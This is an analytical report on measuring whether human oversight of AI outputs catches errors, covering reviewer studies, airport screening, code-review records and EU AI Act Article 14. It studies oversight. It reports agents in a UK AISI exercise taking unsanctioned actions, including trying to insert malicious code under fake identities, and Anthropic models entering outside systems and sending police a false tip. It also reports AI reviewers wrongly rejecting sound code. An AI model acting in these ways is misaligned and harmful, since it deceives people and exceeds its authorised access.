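In a further test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to 6 per cent of flawless-rated answers. Part of the gap arises because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some second raters may also have been persuaded by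 false criticisms, which the researchers could not check because they had no independent ground truth.

AI reviewers have improved much since 2024, but false alarms are still a problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), eight models reviewed 47 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The researchers chose the model that caught the most defects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it also raised the most false alarms.

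That model caught 98 per cent of the defects and wrongly rejected 58 per cent of the sound changes. If 5 per cent of changes were defective, only about one in 12 of its rejections would involve a defect of the kind planted in the test, and a person would have to sort out the rest. Every false rejection included a complaint that the tests for the change were inadequate, so a team could at least handle that complaint separately from claims that the code is wrong.

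The order of the human and AI reviews may also matter. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers should see the AI's comments only after submitting their own, as the ScreenTrustCAD programme kept its AI's result from radiologists until they had read the mammogram. Reviewers would then search the whole change before the AI's comments could narrow their attention. To compare the two orders, an experiment could count how many planted defects people catch in each among those the AI misses, which is h in the formula for two checks.

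## High output volume, time on task and field records

In the experiments described so far, people had a limited number of outputs to check, but at work AI systems can produce more than anyone has time to read. If AI agents produce 600 outputs a day and each takes four minutes to review, the team needs 40 hours of review a day, or five full-time reviewers. A single reviewer working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each output.

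Reviewers also need slack, because outputs arrive irregularly. Suppose they reach one reviewer at random times and take her s minutes each on average, with a wide spread. Let u be the share of her time that reviewing fills. A new output waits while she deals with those ahead of it, so the average wait W is s times the number she has on hand. That number is the arrival rate times W + s, the total time an output spends with her. Since the arrival rate times s equals u, W = u(W + s), which gives

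W = s × u/(1 − u).

| Outputs per day, at four minutes each | Share of an eight-hour day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 96 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 60 to 108 outputs a day makes the wait nine times as long. A reviewer under pressure can keep the queue short by spending less time on each output, so a manager who watches only the queue may not notice that the catch rate is falling.

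### Detection over a long session

Working for longer is another way to cope with volume, but people may become worse at spotting errors as a session goes on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that in vigilance experiments like this, people typically catch fewer targets, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly after 15 to 20 minutes, which means that their sensitivity has declined.

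The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes before they must take a ten-minute break or move to another task. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, since few studies had followed screeners over time. Her laboratory experiment tested 71 professional screeners, who each inspected X-rays in two one-hour sessions. Half of the bags contained a threat in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked without breaks.

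Screeners' sensitivity did not decline over the hour, and breaks did not affect it, though screeners without breaks reported more distress. Their threshold for flagging a bag fell after the first 20 minutes when threats were common, and rose when threats were rarer. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but the full effect appeared only with experience. Telling a reviewer that one command in 50 is dangerous may therefore have little effect if she has just approved 200 harmless ones.

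Buser then tested this at an airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and the software planted over 6,000 images of weapons in their sessions. Their catch rate fell over a session only when they were inspecting many bags per minute. (The thesis prints the statistic for this interaction with the opposite sign, probably by mistake, since its text consistently describes the pattern reported here.) Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in an earlier airport study. Over sessions of up to 30 minutes, the catch rate fell by two percentage points, but only among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 bags a minute, or about one every 11 seconds.

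In realistic screening, the decline is small and depends on pace. But Buser's screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and they stopped after 35 minutes on average. Those still working after 50 minutes probably felt fresh, so the data may understate how much performance would decline if everyone had to continue. Screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster as sessions went on, which suggests a higher threshold for flagging a bag more than a loss of ability. Differences between screeners explained about 10 per cent of the variation in catches, while time, pace and the other measured conditions together explained less than 2 per cent.

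A person who reviews AI outputs one after another resembles an airport screener because she has to decide about each item. Someone who supervises agents that seldom need attention is more like Mackworth's observers, because she doesn't have to respond regularly and can miss the only sign of trouble if her attention lapses for a few seconds. The reassuring airport results therefore apply better to reviewers than to supervisors.

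### Fatigue, rarity or habit

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment could reflect tiredness, but it could also reflect the rarity of danger or habituation to a prompt that always looks the same.

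| Cause | Catch rate | False alarm rate | What should restore the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls | Rises, in the classic pattern | A rest |
| Low base rate | Falls | Falls | A run of dangerous requests |
| Habituation to the prompt | Falls | Falls | A prompt that looks different |

The false alarm rate alone cannot rule out fatigue. Buser discusses Rubinstein's theory that screeners short of mental resources save effort by raising their threshold for flagging a bag, so fatigue could also lower false alarms. Her laboratory experiment varied breaks and the share of bags with threats (the base rate) independently to separate the effects of fatigue and the base rate. The results suggested that the base rate was the main influence on screeners' thresholds, but the experiment did not test habituation.

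An extension of Anthropic's design could separate all three. After 50 harmless prompts, the experimenters would randomly assign testers to carry on, rest for ten minutes, face several dangerous requests in a row, or see prompts in a new format. Because a rest also gives habituation time to fade, a fifth group could spend the ten minutes on other demanding work. Everyone would then receive one more prompt, dangerous for half of each group and harmless for the rest. With about 100 testers per group seeing the dangerous prompt, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a recovery in refusals of dangerous commands from 5 to 17 per cent in one group.

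The remedy depends on why reviewers miss dangerous outputs. Shorter shifts would help tired reviewers, but reviewers who have learned that dangerous outputs are rare need to see more of them, for example through planted errors.

### When checking pays

If a team cannot check everything, it has to decide how much checking is worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

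1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes lost later if it escapes. The expected cost of checking and errors is

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ).

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

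When q is below q†, checking is not worth the time. When q is above q†, the best V leaves an error rate of q† after review, whatever q was. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85 per cent. The best review time would be 12.3 minutes per draft if a tenth of drafts contained errors, and 50 seconds if one in a hundred did. Either way, about 8.5 drafts in a thousand would still be wrong after review. A better AI system would save the reviewer time but would not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate fell below q† and its drafts could be used unchecked.

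In the model, a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold would save about 12 minutes a draft, but the resulting losses would leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall. This assumes an error rate high enough that she still does some checking. If she overestimated the error rate tenfold, she would lose only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that each contained nine figures. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of drafts contained an error.

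| Lookups allowed | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 25 flawed drafts. When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 10 per cent and above, it checked every figure in every review.

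Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 per cent of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures survived in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In many reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer missed each error because it had not looked at a line that would have exposed it.

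These results cannot be applied to people, who tire and may look at an error without recognising it. The 4.5 per cent threshold also assumes that a full check catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a fraction H of errors, the threshold becomes 27/(600H). The experts who reviewed scores for teaching videos caught 44 per cent of errors. At that rate, checking would be worthwhile only if more than about 10 per cent of drafts were wrong.

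A team also has to know q, the share of drafts that are wrong, before it can decide to stop checking. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 67 drafts in full and find no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 4.5 per cent. If an escaped error were ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.45 per cent and the team would need about 670 drafts.

### Records from a company that doubled its output

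Organisations already collect records that bear on human oversight, such as who reviewed a change and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed analyses of such records. It concerns a mid-sized software company that, in June 2025, set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged, or accepted, per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company had labelled about nine in ten pull requests as AI-authored.

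The company reached its goal after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and automated reviewers reviewed more pull requests than people did. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. Yet the rates at which developers reverted or fixed merged changes stayed flat.

The flat rates are mildly reassuring, but they have several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, the AI may have written cleaner code, or human review may never have prevented many of these problems. Some flaws may not have surfaced yet. If the company makes twice as many changes and the failure rate stays the same, it also has twice as many failures to deal with. An approval without comments is equally hard to interpret, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to say.

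He and colleagues had to remove automated accounts before they could measure human review. These accounts produced about 38 per cent of the review entries and half of the comments, so counting them would have made human review look more active than it was.

### What public projects show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public software projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from AI agents, and 16 per cent had at least one review from a person. People may have read some of the pull requests that had no recorded review, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

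Other analyses seem to contradict this. Agarwal and colleagues found that only about 14 per cent of merged agent-written changes lacked human review by early 2026. Their figure covers only merged changes and a later period, and it depends on who counts as a reviewer. They cite research in which only the developer who had set the agent to work examined 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 per cent. Counting that developer as an independent reviewer reverses the finding on whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's.

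Agarwal and colleagues also mention a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that, over time, they approved more and commented less. This looks like habituation, but the reviewers may have learned which agents deserved trust, or the agents may have improved. A project's overall review rate could still rise if more people reviewed agents' work, even if each looked less closely.

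Studies also disagree about how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they generally drew more comments than people's and merged faster, though the overall differences were negligible. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the reviewers were more careful or that the code was worse.

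*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers' workload rose after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Contributors submitted many more pull requests in the first month, and automated submissions kept rising afterwards. Faster review can attract more work, so saving time on each output may not reduce the total hours people spend.

### Overrides in medicine and public administration

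Hospitals log how often doctors dismiss automated warnings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similarly tracking how often people disagree with an agent as they grow tired, citing research by Ancker's team on workload and repeated alerts. A rising dismissal rate is ambiguous. About 88 per cent of the alerts from the American sepsis model were false, so a doctor who dismissed nearly nine in ten might have been judging them well.

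A benefits office could use successful appeals as partial ground truth for decisions that staff make with AI advice. But people appeal when the office refuses them money and rarely when it pays them too much. Appeals would therefore reveal mainly wrongful refusals, and only among people with the time and knowledge to appeal.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open without ground truth |
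|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each output | Whether a thorough check was possible | Whether a long check caught anything |
| Queue length | Whether decisions keep pace with outputs | Whether reviewers kept up by reading less |
| Merges without human review | How many outputs had no recorded human check | Whether someone checked unrecorded, or would have found a flaw |
| Override rate | How often people disagree with the AI | Whether they disagree with the right outputs |
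| Later reversals and appeals | Some of the errors that got through | How many errors nobody has found |

The records are most conclusive when they show that oversight could not have worked. If a reviewer approves a 2,000-line change 20 seconds after first opening it, the timestamps show that she did not read it all, even without ground truth. But timestamps alone can't show that a reviewer who spent an hour on the change would have caught a flaw.

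### Two incidents as case reports

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused, which stopped the attempted breach.

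Oversight worked at every step and prevented harm. The project's rules required a person to review the change, and the reviewer noticed a problem, judged the code to be unsafe and had the power to reject it. But one success is very weak evidence of a catch rate, because a maintainer who catches only 5 per cent of such attempts could still have caught this one. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

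AISI, which was running the exercise, was slower to notice the unsanctioned actions. They began on 25 July, and AISI detected them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff could have intervened from the start, but they had no information that would have prompted them to. After the alert, they stopped all the runs within about an hour.

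Detection took much longer in a case at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one such case, a model sent an American police department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, 81 days earlier. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact on the world.

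The first link was probably the weak one here, because the action did not reach anyone at Anthropic who could recognise the problem in time. The relevant measure is the time from an error to its detection, rather than a catch rate among reviewed outputs. An organisation that averages this time over the incidents it knows about will tend to underestimate it, because undiscovered incidents are missing from the average. Planted incidents would avoid this, since the organisation would know when each one began and could count those still undetected after a month.

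### Sampling, routing, batching and limits

The reviewer with eight hours and 600 outputs has several options. Suppose 30 of the outputs are flawed and she catches 80 per cent of flaws when she spends four minutes on each output. Under Lijo's search formula, she would catch about 27 per cent in 48 seconds. Suppose also that an automated risk score can pick out 120 outputs that contain 21 of the 30 flaws.

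| Approach | Flaws caught | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 600 outputs | 8 | 22 |
| Check a random 120 | 5 | 25 |
| Check the riskiest 120 | 17 | 13 |
| Produce only 120 and check them all | 5 | 1 |

Skimming beats the random sample here only because the formula assumes that the first seconds of checking are the most productive. If the reviewer needs a minute to understand an output, skimming catches almost nothing. A team can test which assumption is closer to the truth by planting errors and varying the time allowed per output.

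Random sampling is a good way to measure quality. If she checks the sampled outputs thoroughly, she can estimate the error rate for all 600 and notice when the AI system gets worse. But a random sample catches few flaws, so it is a poor way to stop a rare, serious error from taking effect.

Routing by risk catches the most flaws among the approaches that keep all 600 outputs. It also raises the share of flawed outputs in the pile she reads from 5 to 17.5 per cent, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. Similar routing helped the Swedish mammography programme cut its reading workload by 44 per cent.

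The risk score is then part of the oversight and must be tested too. In the example, nine flaws remain among the 480 outputs that nobody reads. The team can learn what the score misses only by checking some of these outputs. The reviewer could spend 80 minutes a day on 20 of them, chosen at random. In three working weeks she would check 300, which should contain about six flaws.

AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company discovered that its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity. Reading them all at four minutes each would take 16,000 people a year. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which would still take one person about 300 years to read,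 so the company had Claude review them.

The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Four incidents is a small test, since a method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. An earlier, narrower search showed how routing can fail, because it left out a set of records that included the fourth incident. That incident happened in January but became known only after Anthropic found the missing records in August.

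Batching related outputs saves time because the reviewer has to understand their context only once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the related changes together. If understanding the context takes two of the four minutes per output, a batch of ten related outputs takes 22 minutes instead of 40. The 600 outputs would then need 22 hours of review, which is still too much for one person but manageable for three.

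Reviewing outputs in batches means that the reviewer sees mistakes later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs and no human supervisors took part, so the study does not show that people would have spotted the evidence. Still, the results suggest that a brief check early in a run could prevent much of the work that would have to be undone after a single review at the end.

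Limiting output is the only approach in the table that leaves almost no flaws, but the team produces 480 fewer outputs a day. That may be worthwhile when an error can kill someone or destroy data, but not when the outputs are drafts that nobody will use without further work. The limit is the number of available review minutes, minus a reserve for busy periods, divided by the minutes a proper check takes. Doubling the output target without adding reviewers halves the time for each check, unless the team also changes what people review.

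### Whether using agents erodes the skills that oversight needs

Each of these approaches assumes that the reviewer's ability stays the same over time, which Mitchell and colleagues dispute. To judge an agent's work, a person needs knowledge of the task, an understanding of the current situation and the habit of questioning what she sees. She gets less practice at all three when the agent does the work, so she is least prepared for the rare failures in which her intervention matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

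Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could worsen the problem if they train AI systems on people's approvals. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary without examining it. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour output that is easy to approve, and the next overseer will have even less reason to look closely. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential loop and do not claim to have measured it.

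Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from real work. It includes the drop in unaided detection among the Polish endoscopists, which may have had other causes. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts can let errors through, but they do not prove a loss of skill, since the developers might have found the errors if asked to look.

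Mitchell and colleagues point to a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower connectivity between brain regions, and to reports from programmers that supervising agents is dull. Neither the study nor the reports measure how many errors a person catches. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they unfold. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but not whether people will manage it.

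Airport screening is some evidence against the broadest version of the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In Buser's field study, the screeners' catch rate on planted images rose over the four months, even though some sessions lasted nearly an hour. But screeners still search every bag themselves, and the software shows them at once whether they found the planted weapon. A programmer who has handed most of her coding to an agent gets neither the practice nor the feedback. Giving up the underlying work may therefore harm a person's skill much more than checking things all day does.

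An experiment could test the two explanations separately. A company could randomly assign some programmers to review agents' code full time, and others to do the same but spend one day a week writing code without AI. Half of each group would get immediate feedback on errors planted in the code they review. Every three months, all the programmers would look for a new set of planted errors without AI help. If catch rates fell only among those who never wrote code, the company should have its reviewers regularly write code without AI. If feedback alone kept the rates up, the company could leave the coding to agents and continue giving reviewers feedback on planted errors.

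## Laws, checklists and documents as evidence of oversight

A company that never runs such an experiment may still have many documents about its oversight, such as job descriptions, training certificates and logs of approvals. The European Union's AI Act will give many organisations a reason to keep such documents, because it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

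### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

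Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what a system must enable the people overseeing it to do. An organisation can document each item and can also test most of them.

| What overseers must be able to do | What a document can show | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | They attended a course | How many known failures they recognise |
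| Remain aware of automation bias | They signed a warning about it | How much less accurate they become when the AI is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | They have a manual | How often they can say what an output means |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | Their job description gives them this power | Their catch rate and false alarm rate on a set with planted errors |
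| Intervene or stop the system safely | The system has a stop button | The time from an alarm to a safe halt |

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Most of it concerns what people are able to do, not how often they succeed. The word "effectively" suggests that results matter, but the article does not define it.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest item to test, since a person can know about the bias and still show it. Even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when some of it was wrong. The bias itself is easier to measure. One group of reviewers judges cases in which the AI is wrong, and a comparable group judges the same cases without the AI. If 75 per cent of the unaided judgments are right and 45 per cent of the aided ones are, the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that large takes about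 38 independent judgments in each group. Having the same chance of detecting a drop from 75 to 65 per cent takes about 325.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, 4 per cent of false matches get through. If the second checker simply follows the first, 20 per cent get through, although every match that goes ahead still has two signatures.

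These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system on the market before those dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but a private employer that buys hiring software in 2027 and never gets a redesigned version may remain exempt from Article 14 indefinitely.

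### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods that auditors could use to check compliance. The least demanding is a checklist taken from Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The most demanding is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

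An auditor can use the same checklist in many organisations, but it proves only that the listed items exist. The list is also never complete, because someone can always add another item, such as a maximum shift length. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify in hindsight whatever it did.

An experiment gives direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires people trained in research methods, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since the software and staff change.

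The time an experiment takes depends on what it has to show. To estimate the share of flawed outputs its reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points, a hospital would need to test them on about 95 flawed outputs. If preparing each error takes 20 minutes and reviewing an output takes four, a test that also includes 95 sound outputs needs about 32 hours of preparation and 13 of review. The total is little more than one person's working week, plus the analysis. Repeating the test after monthly software updates would take over 500 hours a year, and comparing several interfaces would take even longer.

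Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it could exempt the organisations that most need testing. An organisation with certificates, a stop button and reviewers who approve everything would clearly pass the checklist and never be tested. It would be safer to choose the method by the possible harm, and to run an experiment wherever a missed error could injure someone or take away their livelihood.

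### Standards still in draft

Technical standards could settle how much testing the law requires in practice. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is a series of draft European standards whose first part covers logging. If the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Delays to the standards were one reason for postponing the rules.

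Part 3, which covers human oversight, was published as a draft by the German standards institute on 7 August 2026, with comments invited until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft's contents, as listed by DIN, distinguish retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Awareness of automation bias and testing for it have separate clauses, which is encouraging, because a test that only asked staff to define the bias would add little to a checklist.

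The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers advice to organisations of all types. It reached the formal enquiry stage in November 2025, and the German comment period closed in February 2026. Following this guidance would not in itself show that reviewers catch errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a practical guideline on Article 14 for use until the European standards are ready.

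Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, analysed 37 British and EU documents. Both the British and the EU documents call for testing and human oversight, but they generally leave the most important choices, the measures and the pass marks, to the organisations they cover. Some go further than a checklist, such as a British framework that recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot an AI's fabrications, bias and irrelevant answers.

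Some British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to a human reviewer. In an experiment, Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight setups with similar accuracy, and applied a rule that referred any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The rule referred 36 per cent of outputs under the default setup, but only 0.9 per cent when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

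Yorke's accuracy figures imply that the default setup would have sent reviewers about 65 per cent of the labels that differed from those of human coders, and the step-by-step setup fewer than 2 per cent. One likely reason is that the software took the score before the model reached its final answer. An organisation using either setup could still truthfully write in its policy that a person reviews every output below the threshold.

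### Green's objection and two replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two faults. People often cannot perform the oversight that the policies assign to them, and requiring it legitimises flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If that official rarely catches errors, the requirement may be worse than having no requirement, because without it the agency might have had to fix or abandon the algorithm.

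Real cases fit both criticisms. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support unemployed people would get. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system produced debt notices for people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded the number issued, and many notices went out without proper review.

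These are well-known failures, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but airport screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, so people can sometimes catch most of what they are checking for. A policy that assumes they can do so still needs evidence from the task in question.

Green proposes requiring this evidence before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. This puts the burden of proof on the agency.

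However, such a rule could block useful systems if it required the wrong evidence. A rule requiring evidence that people correct the AI's mistakes would have blocked the Swedish mammography programme, whose trial showed only that the whole arrangement worked well. An organisation that relies on the whole arrangement should have to show good outcomes, while one that relies on people to catch errors should have to show what share of errors they catch.

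The other reply is to improve the reviewer's role. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from punishment for overriding the system, and showing them examples of its failures during training. It also suggests having a second person judge important cases independently and planting errors to keep reviewers alert. These changes address real obstacles, such as those the Polish advisers faced, but they don't guarantee that reviewers will catch a larger share of errors. For example, the EDPS suggests that reviewers may need to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but doing so did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment catch errors.

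The two replies are compatible. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. It would reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, because human reviewers cannot fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights.

### A signature on every output

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person appears to supervise an AI but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. The documents for such an arrangement may still look complete. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams offer only an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

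A log of approvals is better evidence than a chart. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft 10,000 decision letters a year, and its log shows that a trained caseworker signed each letter before it went out.

| Claim | What the log establishes |
|---|---|
| Someone was responsible for each letter | Yes, if caseworkers don't share logins |
| The caseworker had authority over the letter | In part: her signature was necessary, but she may have been afraid to refuse it |
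| An investigator can trace who approved it and when | Yes, for as long as the office keeps the log |
| The caseworker examined the letter | No, though a signature after two seconds would be evidence that she didn't |
| She caught the flaws | No |

If 4 per cent of 10,000 drafts are flawed, caseworkers who catch and correct 90 per cent of the flawed drafts let 40 bad letters through, while those who catch 10 per cent let 360 through. The log contains 10,000 signatures in both cases. The log can help trace errors, but it may be deleted before they are discovered. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, and an appeal may reveal a mistake after a year.

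Traceability can also direct blame at the wrong person. A log can show which caseworker signed a bad letter, but it may not show that her manager allowed her 40 seconds to read it. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose monitoring review time, override and escalation rates, and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. Only the last of these measures how often reviewers catch errors. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not show whether the recommendations they followed were correct.

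The benefits office could also estimate a catch rate without planting errors if it stored each AI draft with the signed letter. An independent expert would check both versions of 300 randomly chosen letters, without knowing which was which. If 12 drafts were flawed and caseworkers had corrected six of them, the catch rate would be 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 21 to 79 per cent. Checking 1,200 letters would narrow the interval to roughly 36 to 64 per cent. The comparison would also show how often caseworkers had introduced mistakes into sound drafts, which the office could not learn from the signatures or the catch rate.

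## Evidence for a claim of human oversight in a frontier AI safety case

A developer of frontier AI may want to argue that a powerful model is safe to use because people check its work. The developer would then need to know how often those people catch problems. The argument would form part of a safety case, whose structure makes missing evidence easier to see.

In a safety case, an argument connects evidence to a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "engineers stop this agent before it deletes live data". The argument often divides a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can settle. A defeater can undermine the claim, the argument or the evidence. For example, the test results may be correct but come from an older version of the agent, in which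 case the argument fails.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had such goals. It did not try to prove that the model had none. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe and examine this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

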